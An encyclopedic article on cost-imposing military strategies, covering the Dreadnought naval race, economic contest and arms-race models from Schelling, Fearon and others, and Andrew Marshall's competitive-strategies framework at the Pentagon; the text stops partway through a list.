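# Cost-imposing strategies: trying to exhaust a rival through arms competition

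## What it means to make a rival overspend

A cost-imposing strategy is a peacetime military choice meant to place a greater burden on the rival responding to it than on the country making it. The choice can be a new weapon, a deployment or a plan of operations. The burden is mostly money, but it can also be trained people, factory time or other forces the rival has to give up. American strategists worked on the idea during the Cold War and have recently returned to it with China in mind. They often cite HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906 during its naval rivalry with Germany, as an earlier success.

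*Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns and steamed at 21 knots, while earlier battleships reached at most 18 or 19. It made every older battleship second-rate, including those that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had been building since 1898 to challenge British control of the North Sea. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), a history of the rivalry, describes the changes this forced on Germany. The surprise nearly drove Tirpitz to resign. He suspended his building programme while his yards worked out how to copy the British design. In 1906 he obtained a law that let him build 58 ships of the new type in place of the 38 battleships and 20 cruisers already authorised, and a second law in 1908 sped up construction. He expected each new ship to cost twice as much as an old one. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which joins the North Sea to the Baltic, so Germany had to widen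 it, work that lasted until June 1914.

Judged only by what it cost Germany, then, the ship looks like a bargain for Britain. Krepinevich, Chin and Harrison (2012) took that view in *Strategy in Austerity*, a study for an American defence think tank. In a passage that National Review quotes, they called Britain "fairly adept at cost-imposition" because its industry could build good ships quickly and so upset its rivals' plans.

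But Britain paid too. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014), a paper by a US Air Force colonel, points out that Britain had the most to lose by making older warships obsolete, because it owned the world's dominant fleet of them. The Royal Navy retired 150 ships, and the replacements cost as much as 30 percent more than the class before them. Ekman cites an earlier assessment that Britain and Germany devoted equivalent resources and industrial capacity to modernizing their navies. Britain also gave up part of its lead. By Skold's count, it had 39 first-rate capital ships to Germany's 8 in 1898, but a margin of only about three to two in 1914. Critics of Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, blamed him for erasing the advantage Britain had in older ships, though Britain never lost its lead in battleships, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia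 of the First World War.

Even these figures are less certain than they look. Skold puts the extra cost of *Dreadnought* at only £181,000 over an earlier battleship. If that were a 30 percent increase, the earlier ship would have cost about £600,000, but Skold prices even a lightly gunned battlecruiser of the period at £1 million, so the two estimates probably rest on different comparisons. The 150 retirements are hard to count as a cost because Fisher had begun laying up obsolete ships before *Dreadnought* to save money. British naval budgets clearly rose, from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.55 million in 1914, and Skold judges that Britain exerted itself more heavily than Germany did.

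It is also unclear whether anyone in London set out to make Germany overspend. The government brought Fisher in with orders to find savings. Navy General Board, a naval history site, cites a policy summary of January 1907 in which Fisher treated cost effectiveness as the ship's main advantage. Skold accepts that Fisher had his own reasons for remaking the navy, but holds that Germany was among his top priorities. Even so, Fisher could have wanted a better fleet than Germany's without caring what Germany spent. Ekman argues more broadly that the histories in this literature mostly record successes, that their accounting is incomplete, and that it is often doubtful whether anyone planned the result or historians found it afterwards.

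### Neighbouring ideas

The usual rough measure of success is the exchange ratio, which is the amount the rival spends on its response divided by the amount the first side spent to provoke it. A ratio above one means the rival is spending more. If the assessment that Britain and Germany spent equivalent resources on their naval race is right, the ratio for the race as a whole was close to one, which would not count as success by this measure.

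Deterrence, as an essay in Military Strategy Magazine defines it, means making people decide not to do something, such as launching an attack. Cost imposition as Ekman describes it, by contrast, usually depends on the rival doing something, and doing it expensively. The same weapon can serve both purposes, and the terms overlap. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), writing about cyber operations, use "cost imposition" to mean threatening an adversary with costs, or inflicting them, to influence what it does in a crisis or an armed conflict.

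Others use "cost imposition" to mean wartime damage. *Maritime Cost Imposition* (2026), published by the maritime security forum CIMSEC, urges the US Navy to prepare to deny China the use of the sea with cheap, specialized systems while its high-end ships carry out "global maritime punishment". China has spent two decades building infrastructure and acquiring assets around the world while its military strength has remained regional, which CIMSEC regards as a weakness to exploit. This is close to attrition, which wears an enemy down by destroying what it has. A cost-imposing strategy in the strict sense destroys nothing and leads the rival to choose to spend its own money.

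Competitive strategy means setting one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over decades, an approach that the American defence analyst Andrew Marshall set out in 1972. Mahnken (2014), in *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, treats cost imposition as one type of competitive strategy. A competitive strategy can succeed without raising the rival's total spending. It may instead divert the rival's resources into forces that pose less of a threat to one's own side. Germany's fleet shows how valuable such diversion can be, although British planners did not arrange it. Ekman notes that Germany had two fewer army corps because it paid for the fleet it chose to build around 1900. The fleet mattered little in the First World War, whereas the corps might have made a difference in the trenches.

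### Where cost imposition sits among the alternatives

Making a rival overspend is one of several ways a country can respond to a rival's strength, and it is seldom the easiest. Ekman ranks these options by how much military advantage a country gains relative to the hardship it takes on.

The least competitive response is acquiescence, in which a country leaves its rival's strength unanswered. Ekman counts 28 countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own because the American arsenal protects them. Such a country saves money, but it gives up some independence and may be exposed if war comes. The next response is accepted competition, in which a country builds a matching or countering force and tries to win, draw level, or fall less far behind. It can also do this more efficiently, as China did in the mid-1990s by buying discounted fighter aircraft from the former Soviet Union.

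A competitive strategy goes further by picking contests in which the country already holds an advantage. Ekman's example is American submarine hunting in the 1980s, which drew on better acoustics and signal processing and on bases near Soviet waters. The Soviets responded in part by designing a surface fleet to defend the seas near home, which left it less able to threaten American shores. Ekman ranks cost imposition highest, calling it the "Holy Grail" of military competition, because the country gets its advantage and the rival suffers the greater hardship. He also thinks it is rare, and that most military rivalries are only accepted or efficient competition.

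The ranking assumes that a country wants its rival to be weaker, but Ekman admits that this is not always true. For instance, a country may prefer a rival that has firm control of its nuclear weapons.

Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, sorts strategies by what they work on. He has four approaches, and a country can combine them:

- Denial tries to convince a rival's leaders that they cannot reach their aims by force. Taiwan could do this by hardening itself against Chinese coercion.
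- Cost imposition tries to convince them that the price of reaching those aims is too high and that accommodation would suit them better.
- Attacking a rival's strategy means leading it into self-defeating behaviour, or at least shaking its faith in its own plans. Mahnken's example is AirLand Battle, an American war-fighting doctrine of the 1970s and 1980s that played on the Soviet need to choreograph operations in advance.
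- Attacking a rival's political system means working on the factions inside it, as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence research programme announced in 1983, may have done to the Soviet leadership.

In Mahnken's account, cost imposition can succeed in two ways. The rival may find an activity too expensive and drop it, so its spending falls, or it may spend heavily on something harmless or wasteful, so its spending rises or moves. A rise or fall in the rival's budget therefore can't prove success unless the planners wrote down beforehand which outcome they wanted. It is also hard to predict which will happen because, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1967, small differences in how much a rival wants a capability can produce large differences in its response.

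### Four questions for every case

Any claim that one side made another overspend has to survive four questions:

1. Did the first side intend to impose the cost?
2. Did the rival react, and did it react to this choice in particular?
3. What did each side pay?
4. Could the rival have answered cheaply?

Showing that a state meant to make its rival overspend requires evidence from before the rival reacted. Accounts that officials write after a success are weak evidence. They also favor successes, since, as Ekman remarks, Secretaries of Defense do not tout failures in their annual reports to Congress. Failed attempts at cost imposition are also hard to distinguish from ordinary competition without knowing what the planners wanted, so the list of failures is almost certainly too short.

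Answering the second question requires guessing what the rival would have done anyway. Tirpitz plainly reacted to *Dreadnought*, but Germany had begun its fleet eight years earlier and would have gone on building something, so only the spending beyond that counts. Armed services also have their own reasons for wanting money, which is why Mahnken warns planners against treating the other side as a single decision-maker. Sometimes a rival hardly reacts. The aircraft carrier first appeared in 1918, and Ekman could find only three countries, the United States, France and Brazil, that had carriers with catapults and arresting gear almost a century later. Other navies found them too expensive or too hard to organize.

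Most claims about making a rival overspend are weakest on what each side paid. The price of a fighter aircraft leaves out its pilots, mechanics, bases and refuelling tankers, and secret programmes do not show up at all. The choice of starting date can also reverse the conclusion about which side came out ahead. The Soviet Union fielded new fighters in 1970 and 1975, the United States replied with the F-15 and F-16 in 1976 and 1978, and the Soviet Union replied to those in 1983 and 1985. Ekman asks which of these dates should be used to decide the winner, and there is no good answer. The size of the two economies matters too, because a rich country can afford a bad exchange ratio against a poor one more or less indefinitely.

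Besides costing money, a strategy that provokes a rival into arming can lead either side to consider preventive war, which is war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. As the German fleet grew, several British editors discussed sinking it in harbour, and Fisher too was ready to strike first if necessary. An exchange ratio does not account for this risk.

The fourth question concerns asymmetric responses, in which a state answers a weapon with a cheap countermeasure instead of building the same weapon. Germany had such options. Torpedo boats could make a close blockade of its coast dangerous, and a faction in its navy wanted to raid British merchant shipping with cruisers. Skold considers commerce raiding the more viable strategy. Germany instead chose to compete in battleships, which Britain could build faster and at a lower price per ship. If *Dreadnought* did impose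 a cost, it was largely because Tirpitz had already chosen the most expensive kind of response.

### Total mobilization

The most ambitious aim is to make a rival keep responding to arms buildups until it can afford nothing else. This would be total mobilization, in which a country devotes nearly all of its economy's spare output to military competition. Spare output is what remains after a society has kept its people able to live and work and maintained its equipment.

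Exhausting a rival requires far more than imposing a heavy peacetime burden on it, as Britain's experience illustrates. Skold calculates that British defence spending averaged about 2 percent of gross national product a year between 1875 and 1898, and 3.1 percent between 1903 and 1913. The rise was steep by the standards of the time, and ministers who wanted the money for social reform resented it. Yet Britain introduced old age pensions in 1908, in the middle of the arms race, and its national debt fell from 33.6 percent of national product in 1898 to 27.7 percent in 1914.

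A government can carry a burden of that size for decades, but it can also choose to drop it. In Skold's account, Germany turned its attention back to the European continent after 1912 and made conciliatory gestures towards Britain. An arms race would drive a rival to total mobilization only if the rival kept responding long after giving up, negotiating or attacking had become better options.

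## When a rival answers a threat by spending more

Since the 1960s, economists have studied when a rival will keep responding to an arms buildup. They first assumed that the rival had a fixed military budget and studied how it would divide the money. Later work treated the size of the budget as the rival's choice. The same threat can make a rival spend more or less, depending on prices and on what the rival wants. A rival that dislikes both options may prefer to fight.

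### What an enemy's costs are worth

In 1965 the economist Frederic Scherer objected to the common advice that a country choosing a strategy should count its enemy's costs as well as its own. Scherer thought this made sense only if the enemy had a fixed amount to spend on defence or if the aim was to ruin the enemy's economy. In his view, recent history did not support the assumption that defence budgets were fixed, and ruining the Soviet economy seemed an unwise aim for the United States. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, set out to defend the advice but came to think it was right only in a narrow case.

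The narrow case is a zero-sum contest, in which every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. In a war with twelve fronts, a commander who can study only one needs the idea of cost to allow for what happens on the rest. If a raid on that front makes the enemy burn fuel, the commander counts the fuel as a cost because losing it weakens enemy forces elsewhere. Analysing all twelve fronts together would show that weakening directly, so the commander would not need a separate idea of cost. An enemy's cost therefore matters only through what it takes away from other uses that affect one's own side. A fuel shortage that merely leaves civilians cold has no value in the contest if their ruler is indifferent to them.

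This makes money a poor way to compare costs. Schelling argues that such a comparison needs an "exchange rate" that converts the enemy's losses into military consequences for one's own side. Currency markets don't provide that rate, and percentages of national product do so only if the two economies are comparable. The exchange ratio has the same weakness because it compares what each side spent without measuring what the rival gave up.

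Someone once asked Schelling whether he would buy a hundred-dollar nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet. Anyone who values being alive should buy the vest, even though it costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet. The cost ratio matters instead to the gunman, who has to decide whether to buy a bullet that the vest will stop. The bullet is a waste of money if vests are cheap, but an excellent investment if they are expensive, as long as the gunman wanted to make the target pay for a vest and the target would otherwise have spent the money on something that matters to the gunman.

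### A rival with a fixed budget

Few military rivalries are zero-sum, since both sides lose from a war and want to avoid starting one by accident. Some of the things a rival can buy are therefore much less worrying than others. Schelling examined the implications by supposing that the rival must divide a fixed budget between missiles and the sites that hold them.

A rival that crowds its missiles onto a few sites gets a large force that is useful for striking first but easy to destroy. If it spreads them over many sites instead, the force is smaller, but more of it can survive an attack and strike back. A country that mainly wants to avoid war would rather its rival spread them out.

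Let the rival's budget be K. Missiles cost 1 each and sites cost a each, so a rival with Y sites can afford K − aY missiles. Its opponent has M missiles and aims the same number, M/Y, at every site. If a site has a chance P of surviving one attacking missile, it has a chance P^(M/Y) of surviving them all. The expected number of missiles left after an attack is then

(K − aY) × P^(M/Y)

A rival that cares only about striking back chooses Y to maximize this. Each extra site takes money away from missiles but also thins out the attack on the other sites.

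If the opponent develops a device that threatens sites, and the rival can neutralize it only by adding smoke screens, police dogs or anti-aircraft batteries at each one, the price of a site effectively rises. Schelling gives the algebra without numbers, so this example assumes that K = 100, M = 100 and P = 0.5, and that the price of a site doubles.

| | Site price 1 | Site price 2 |
|---|---|---|
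| Number of sites | 55.5 | 33.7 |
| Spending on sites | 55.5 | 67.3 |
| Missiles | 44.5 | 32.7 |
| Chance that a site survives | 29% | 13% |
| Missiles expected to survive | 12.8 | 4.2 |

When the price of a site rises, the rival buys fewer sites but spends more in total, because it cuts its purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rises. Economists call such demand inelastic. The rival limits its cuts because having fewer sites means a heavier attack on each one. Here the attack rises from about 1.8 missiles per site to about 3, and each additional missile halves a site's chance of survival.

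The result does not depend on the numbers. If s is the share of the budget that goes on sites, the best choice satisfies

s²/(1 − s) = −aM ln P / K

The left side grows with s, and the right side grows with the price a (the minus sign is there because the logarithm of a probability is negative). When sites become more expensive, the rival therefore always spends a larger share on them and buys fewer missiles. The device has reduced the rival's first-strike force by about a quarter without destroying anything. It has also cut the force that could retaliate by two-thirds, which may be a drawback for a country that wants its rival to feel secure.

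Schelling warns that a minor change to the model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the rival also sees some use in striking first, and values every missile it owns a tenth as much as one that survives. When sites cost 1, it still spends about half its budget on them and buys about 50 missiles. When they cost 2, dispersal is no longer worthwhile, and the rival does best by putting 98 missiles on a single site. The device has nearly doubled the force that could launch a surprise attack. To predict which outcome they would get, planners would need to know how much the rival values a first strike, which is the kind of information rivals hide.

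A second example in the chapter shows that money can be a poor measure of the result. The rival has 100 missiles at $1 each, half of which would survive an attack, and it wants 50 survivors. It could buy invulnerable missiles at $2.20 each, but 50 would cost $110. Its opponent then develops a device that can destroy three-quarters of the cheaper missiles. The rival switches to 50 invulnerable ones and pays $10 more than it had planned. On cost alone this is a poor return for the opponent, and the device may well have cost more than $10. But the rival's first-strike force has fallen from 100 missiles to 50, which may be worth far more to the opponent than the $10.

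Schelling then adds a still flimsier missile, a quarter of which would survive. The rival prefers the 50 invulnerable missiles if the flimsier ones cost $0.57 each, or $114 for 200, but buys all 200 if they cost $0.53 each, or $106 in total. This four-cent difference determines whether its opponent faces 50 missiles or 200, although the rival's costs barely change. Schelling concludes that outside a zero-sum contest, one cannot tell from an enemy's costs how much one's own side has gained, or whether it has gained at all. No exchange rate can correct for this, so the planner has to work out what the rival will buy.

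Sometimes a country wants its rival to own something, such as a warning system that doesn't give false alarms. Threatening to interfere with that system can still be worthwhile if the rival will protect it at any price, because the rival will then have less money for more dangerous forces. But if the protection is too expensive, the rival will go without it, and both sides will be more likely to stumble into a war.

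### Luring money into defence

The same reasoning applies to diversion. In Schelling's version, a country threatens its rival's cities and other targets of little military value. Destroying them would bring no military advantage, so the threat is useful only for what it makes the rival do beforehand.

If a country's threat is certain to deter its rival from war, the country gains nothing more by making the rival divert money to defence, and it should hope that an adequate defence is prohibitively expensive. If the threat would not stop a rival bent on war, the country should hope that the rival spends as much as possible on protecting itself. The price of protection then has to be low enough that the rival will buy it, but high enough to reduce what it can spend on other forces. Suppose the rival would pay up to 30 to shield its cities. A shield that costs 5 would take little from the rest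 of its forces, and one that costs 29 would take a lot. If the shield costs 40, the rival won't buy it, and the money the country spent on the threat will have achieved nothing.

Between those extremes, a country has to give up some deterrence to divert some of its rival's spending into defence, because a rival will not pay for a defence that doesn't work. The rival may also respond by building a force to threaten the country's cities. It may be indifferent between doing that and shielding its own cities, though the country would prefer that it chose the shield. A country that adopts an offensive posture to provoke a defensive one can end up with both sides on the offensive, which Schelling thinks could be its worst outcome.

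The chapter takes its historical example from Burton Klein's study of the German war economy. At the height of the Second World War, up to a third of German military production went into active defence against air attack. The diversion was large, but it happened under actual bombing, and the bombers were expensive too. Schelling adds that the example fits the argument only to the extent that Germany was trying to save its people and not just its capacity to fight. American planners later applied similar reasoning in peacetime to bombers and Soviet air defences.

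A state trying to divert a rival's resources also has less reason to keep a new weapon secret. In a zero-sum contest, hiding the weapon makes sense because it is always better if the enemy doesn't adapt to it. But a weapon meant to divert resources is useless until the rival knows about it and starts spending.

### When the rival can choose its budget

Schelling held the budget fixed to keep the problem simple, but a government facing a new threat can also raise taxes, borrow or pull back from the competition. Economists usually study this choice with a model called a contest, in which two sides compete for a prize worth V, such as territory or influence. They need not fight for it. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) point out in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that what would happen in a war also shapes the terms of a peace settlement or a cold war.

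Side 1 puts in effort x1 at a cost of c1 per unit, and side 2 puts in x2 at a cost of c2. Each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, so side 1's net gain is

V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c1x1

One more unit of effort raises side 1's winnings by V × x2/(x1 + x2)². Side 1 should keep adding effort until this equals c1. Side 2 reasons in the same way, which gives two conditions:

V × x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1

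V × x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing the first by the second shows that c1x1 = c2x2, so both sides spend the same amount of money even if one is much more efficient. Adding the two conditions gives a total effort of V/(c1 + c2). Putting that total back into the second condition gives x1 = V × c2/(c1 + c2)², and multiplying by c1 gives what each side spends:

V × c1c2/(c1 + c2)²

| Rival's unit cost ÷ own unit cost | Outlay of each side | Rival's share of the prize | Rival's net gain |
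|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V |
| 2 | 0.22V | 33% | 0.11V |
| 4 | 0.16V | 20% | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.08V | 9% | 0.01V |

When two rivals are equally matched, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on arms, so together they use up half of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) note in *Economics of Conflict*, their survey of the field, that both would do better by disarming and splitting the prize evenly. The rivals can't simply agree to do so, because if one side were unarmed, the other could take nearly everything with very few weapons.

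The lower rows of the table suggest that a large cost advantage makes it harder to exhaust a rival. A country with a four-to-one advantage wins 80 percent of the prize, but its rival spends only 0.16V, about a third less than an equal would. This is the discouragement effect, in which a rival spends less because it is too far behind to gain much from competing. A breakthrough that gives a country a large lead will therefore save its rival money. To make the rival spend more, a country would have to start from behind and catch up. If it began at a four-to-one disadvantage and reached equality, its rival's spending would rise from 0.16V to 0.25V.

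The exchange ratio for the whole contest is 1 in every row because both sides always spend the same amount. The more efficient side wins a larger share of the prize but doesn't make its rival outspend it. The assessment that Britain and Germany devoted equivalent resources to their naval race fits this pattern, though one case can't confirm it.

A more general formula in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) makes the reason clearer. Each side's spending is proportional to V multiplied by both sides' chances of winning, so it rises with the stakes and, for given stakes, is highest when each side has an even chance. Spending also depends on r, which measures how sharply the outcome responds to effort. With r = 1 and a single contest, the formula reduces to the one above.

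Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, review a wider range of contests between unequal players. They report that differences in how much the players value the prize usually reduce total spending and may keep the less interested player out. In one study they cite, an organizer who wants more effort from the keener contestant counts that contestant's effort at less than its full value, which makes the contest closer. In an arms race, this would mean a state holding back part of its advantage so that its rival keeps competing, a policy most defence ministries would be reluctant to defend in parliament.

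#### Equal spending and unequal burdens

Equal spending can still be a much heavier burden for the poorer side. Suppose each side spends 16 billion, and one has an economy of 1,000 billion while the other has 200 billion. The richer side gives up 1.6 percent of its output and the poorer side 8 percent. This is the best argument for the exhaustion strategy in the contest model. But the value of the prize still limits how much the rival spends, so the rival reaches the limits of its budget only when the prize is very large relative to its economy.

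A rich country can lose more than a poor one from an arms race, even when the poor one carries the heavier burden. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a model in which the only prize is everything the two sides produce, which is an extreme assumption for peacetime rivalry. Suppose one side has resources of 120 and the other 80, with equal productivity. Each puts 50 into weapons, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. They produce 100 between them with the rest, and each can expect to get half, so the richer side falls from 120 to 50 and the poorer from 80 to 50. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". The poorer side arms more heavily for its size because it has less to lose by producing less and more to gain by taking.

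These results also depend on the rule that relates weapons to winnings. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such rules. *War and Conflict in Economics*, a later review, found that laboratory and field data often confirm the basic implications of conflict theory but also raise serious problems for the standard models.

#### Matching, then giving up

Under another rule, the side that makes the greater effort wins the whole prize. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, work out how two players should behave in such a contest, where the loser also pays. Both must keep their effort unpredictable, and the weaker one may sometimes stay out. If the prize has a fixed value V and one side has four times the other's unit cost, their formulas imply that the weaker side spends nothing three-quarters of the time. Each side spends V/8 on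 average, compared with V/2 between equals, so the cost gap discourages spending more than it does when the sides share the prize.

Betto and Thomas also model contests in which effort damages the prize, as when an invader wrecks the territory it is trying to take. The player with higher costs can then do better than the other, because some of its efforts make the prize less attractive to its rival. When competition damages the prize, a cost advantage is therefore a less reliable guide to who will give up.

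In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), the rival reacts in both ways, one after the other. The model simplifies one that analysts at RAND, an American research organization, first posed around 1951 to study weapons. A defender first decides how well to protect a system. An attacker then decides how many attempts to make, each with the same cost and chance of getting through. The attacker gains G if at least one attempt succeeds.

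In Ebel and Mitra's worked example, G is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and each attempt has a 75 percent chance of success if the defender does nothing. The attacker then makes about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions). As protection improves, the attacker needs more attempts to have a good chance of succeeding, so it makes more, up to a peak of about 3.7, when each attempt has a 24 percent chance of success. Further protection makes the attacker cut back, and it stops entirely when the chance per attempt falls to about 9.5 percent. Ebel and Mitra call what the defender must spend to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

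They compare this with the Cold War, offering only as a tempting conjecture that the Soviet Union may have matched American spending until it could no longer keep up. The model doesn't support the idea of exhaustion very well. The attacker's spending peaks at 1/e of the possible gain, or about 37 percent, and the attacker withdraws when further effort would lose money. A rival that behaved this way would quit long before it went bankrupt. To ruin itself, it would have to misjudge its chances or have some other reason to keep spending, such as fear of what would happen if it stopped.

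### When the rival would rather fight

The rival in these models can only spend more or give up, but a real government can also go to war. Schelling made this point against the idea of a "game of economic ruin", which is not zero-sum if war is an alternative and would be worse than ruin. Driving a rival towards ruin may then lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off. A government can also use the danger of war to extort concessions, so the side with the stronger economy doesn't necessarily have the stronger bargaining position.

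*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models states that can arm repeatedly, keep what they have built and attack at any time. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if the ratio of its weapons to the defender's reaches a set level. Two equal states build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one more weapon while the other stood still. If the required ratio is three to one, each stops after one weapon. If it is 1.5 to one, each builds three. As the required ratio approaches one to one, the states stop at higher and higher numbers of weapons, until in the limit they build in every period forever without attacking.

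In a fuller version of Fearon's model, where the chance of victory changes gradually with the balance of arms, states may fight rather than pay for the long buildup that a strategist of exhaustion would want. If the cost of reaching a stable level of arms is high enough, they prefer to fight at the start, with an even chance of winning. This is more likely when the technology favours attack and when conquest is worth a lot relative to the cost of war. Both conditions also make the buildup longer and more expensive, so in this model the races that would drain a rival most are also the ones it has most reason to escape by fighting. If one state can build faster than the other, both may arm for a while before the risk of war appears, so a quiet first few years are not strong evidence that the race is safe.

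Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, builds on work by Robert Powell and others to make the general argument that states fight when peace would use up more of their resources than war. Suppose two equal sides have 100 between them and a war would destroy 20. If peace required no arms, they could split the 100 and both do better than by fighting. But suppose each must spend 15 on arms over the years to keep the peace, while the winner of a war would no longer need them. Peace then leaves 70 to share. War leaves 80 for the winner, so each side, with an even chance of winning, can expect 40. No division of 70 gives both sides 40, so at least one will prefer to fight.

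The sides in this example could still do better by agreeing not to arm, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Coe applies the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he attributes to the cost of maintaining the balance of power with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. On his account, the United States started the war to end a continuing expense, even though it was the stronger and far richer side. A country that tries to wear its rival down by arming therefore has to consider how long it would be willing to keep paying.

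In Coe's explanation, a state attacks because it finds the cost of staying level too high. It need not expect to become weaker, as it would in a preventive war in the strict sense. In practice the two motives can merge. A government that can't afford to keep up for another ten years knows it will fall behind once it stops spending, so it may attack while it is still roughly equal. The financial pressure meant to make it yield would then have given it a reason for preventive war.

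Arming by one side can also lead the other to arm more. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues that when a state arms to deter an attack, paying for the arms makes peace less attractive to it. The state then has less to lose from war, so its rival needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the rival too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a government that cares a great deal about the future may be more willing to fight now than a short-sighted one, because victory can change the two sides' positions for a long time.

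By the same arithmetic, a rival with nuclear weapons should accept a much heavier arms burden before choosing war. If war would destroy 90 of the 100 instead of 20, the two sides would have to spend more than 90 on arms before fighting looked better. But Coe notes that making war too destructive to choose can leave both sides worse off if the cost of peace doesn't fall too, because they lose the option of fighting and still have to pay for the arms.

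## Andrew Marshall's framework and the Pentagon's Competitive Strategies Initiative

Economic models of arms competition usually treat a rival as a single buyer who compares costs and gains. Andrew Marshall, whose ideas shaped American planning for the long rivalry with the Soviet Union, thought this described Moscow's behavior poorly. He saw the Soviet government as a set of organizations with their own habits, budgets and conflicting aims. He thought that understanding them would give a better chance of predicting what the Soviet Union would buy.

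Marshall joined RAND in 1949. In 1968 he succeeded James Schlesinger, a future Secretary of Defense, as its director of strategic studies, and in the early 1970s he moved to the Pentagon to run its new Office of Net Assessment. Net assessment means comparing two sides' overall military positions to judge how a competition is going. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *"Final Coordination" Draft of the FY 1988 Annual Defense Report* (1986) goes beyond counting weapons to include training, leadership, morale and the ability to achieve surprise. It also says the balance should be judged by whether it serves American objectives, regardless of which side has the bigger programmes.

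### The 1972 report

Marshall set out his framework in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (R-862-PR), an April 1972 report for the US Air Force. The government declassified the report in March 2010. Its summary has also appeared in German, as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972).

The United States and the Soviet Union were then a month away from signing their first agreement to limit strategic arms. Marshall argued that the strategic competition would continue whatever the talks produced, and that the way the United States competed could influence its character more than treaties could. The country therefore needed to decide what it wanted from the competition and work out a strategy for getting it.

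Much of the summary is about American waste, and Marshall concluded that the United States was not an effective competitor. He believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken it in the size of its strategic forces and in spending on them, though he admitted that spending was very hard to compare. American planners still used methods from the years when the United States was far ahead, and they spent freely on expensive precautions against unlikely dangers. Because their resources in any given period were essentially fixed, this left less for more likely dangers and for making Soviet problems worse. Marshall warned that rising costs could drive the United States out of the race.

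Marshall proposed looking for areas where the United States had an advantage and the Soviet Union had difficulties, and steering the competition towards them. In research, the United States would choose some fields to lead in and let the Soviets lead in others, which might save money. He also thought the United States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in certain areas, and so divert resources from forces that threatened the United States more. Such diversion works much as it does in Schelling's example of a rival with a fixed budget.

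*New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990) reviews the Pentagon programme that grew out of these ideas. It summarises Marshall's standard as achieving American goals at less cost than the Soviets would incur in achieving theirs. An exchange ratio is narrower because it covers only what a rival spends to answer a particular provocation. A country could meet Marshall's standard by cutting waste at home, even if its rival's spending didn't rise.

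Marshall's example of an imposed cost concerns weapons that can destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos built to survive a nuclear attack. A country facing such weapons may have to pay for elaborate countermeasures or retire the threatened system and lose its investment. Marshall therefore opposed giving up these weapons in the hope that Moscow would do the same. But they also make striking first more attractive. Marshall included stability among the likely American goals, but he wanted his framework to help rebut people who treated it as the overriding one.

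### Why organizations might react predictably

Marshall considered it either demonstrably false or highly questionable that each superpower's strategic forces developed in close response to the other's, as many arms control advocates believed in 1972. He wrote that almost all of the more serious classified studies found slower and more complex interactions. On both sides, many organizations with conflicting goals took part in each decision, and their internal procedures delayed and weakened any reaction.

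A strategy that depends on a rival's reactions may still work when the rival is slow and distracted, because organizations have lasting preferences, and these may be easier to predict than a government's calculations. Balzer (2024) describes how Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus applied this idea to long-term trends in Soviet military spending. They concluded that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders predisposed to invest heavily in air defences and in nuclear forces for use in nearby theatres. The Soviet Union also had a separate, privileged air defence service. The Ground Forces, which initially controlled the strategic missiles, did not share the US Air Force's interest in intercontinental strikes.

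On this reasoning, a new American threat to Soviet airspace gives the air defence service a case for more money, and leaders who remember the German invasion of 1941 are inclined to agree. The service's officers, factories and mission all give it reasons to choose expensive air defences. A planner who assumed that the Soviet Union would respond as the United States would, would not expect this spending.

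If history and bureaucracy already inclined the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence, however, it would have spent much of that money anyway. The traits that make a reaction predictable therefore also make it hard to show that there was one. In *Competitive Strategies*, a later chapter on applying the method to the spread of weapons, Andre advises planners to look for responses that fit an opponent's existing values and interests. But he concedes that the Soviets often did the unexpected during the Cold War, sometimes with major consequences.

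Marshall took some of his ideas from business. He had followed efforts at Harvard Business School to develop the study of corporate strategy, and he wanted the Pentagon to think like a firm with a long-term competitor. In *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, Shishko (1979) distinguished this business-policy school from a rival "neotraditional economics" school.

### Weinberger's initiative

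Marshall suggested improvements in strategic planning to several Secretaries of Defense, with modest results. Caspar Weinberger went much further than the others. His special adviser Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had known Marshall at RAND, urged Weinberger to create a formal programme. On 5 February 1986 Weinberger told Congress that competitive strategies would be "a major theme of the Department of Defense" for the rest of the Reagan administration.

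Weinberger's secret planning guidance from the first two years of the administration had already stressed imposing costs on the Soviets. In 1986 he set out to have the whole department plan this way. Not everyone saw the need. When his office asked for examples of competitive strategies, a senior official in one of the armed services replied that the service's existing budget plan was one.

The method resembled thinking ahead in chess. Planners had to consider at least three steps: an American move, the Soviet response and the American counter-move. They looked from five years ahead to twenty or more, because they wanted strengths and weaknesses that neither side could quickly change. In Andre's account, they could seek an advantage in several ways:

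- leading the Soviets to put resources into less threatening forces;
- encouraging them to keep forces that the United States could easily defeat;
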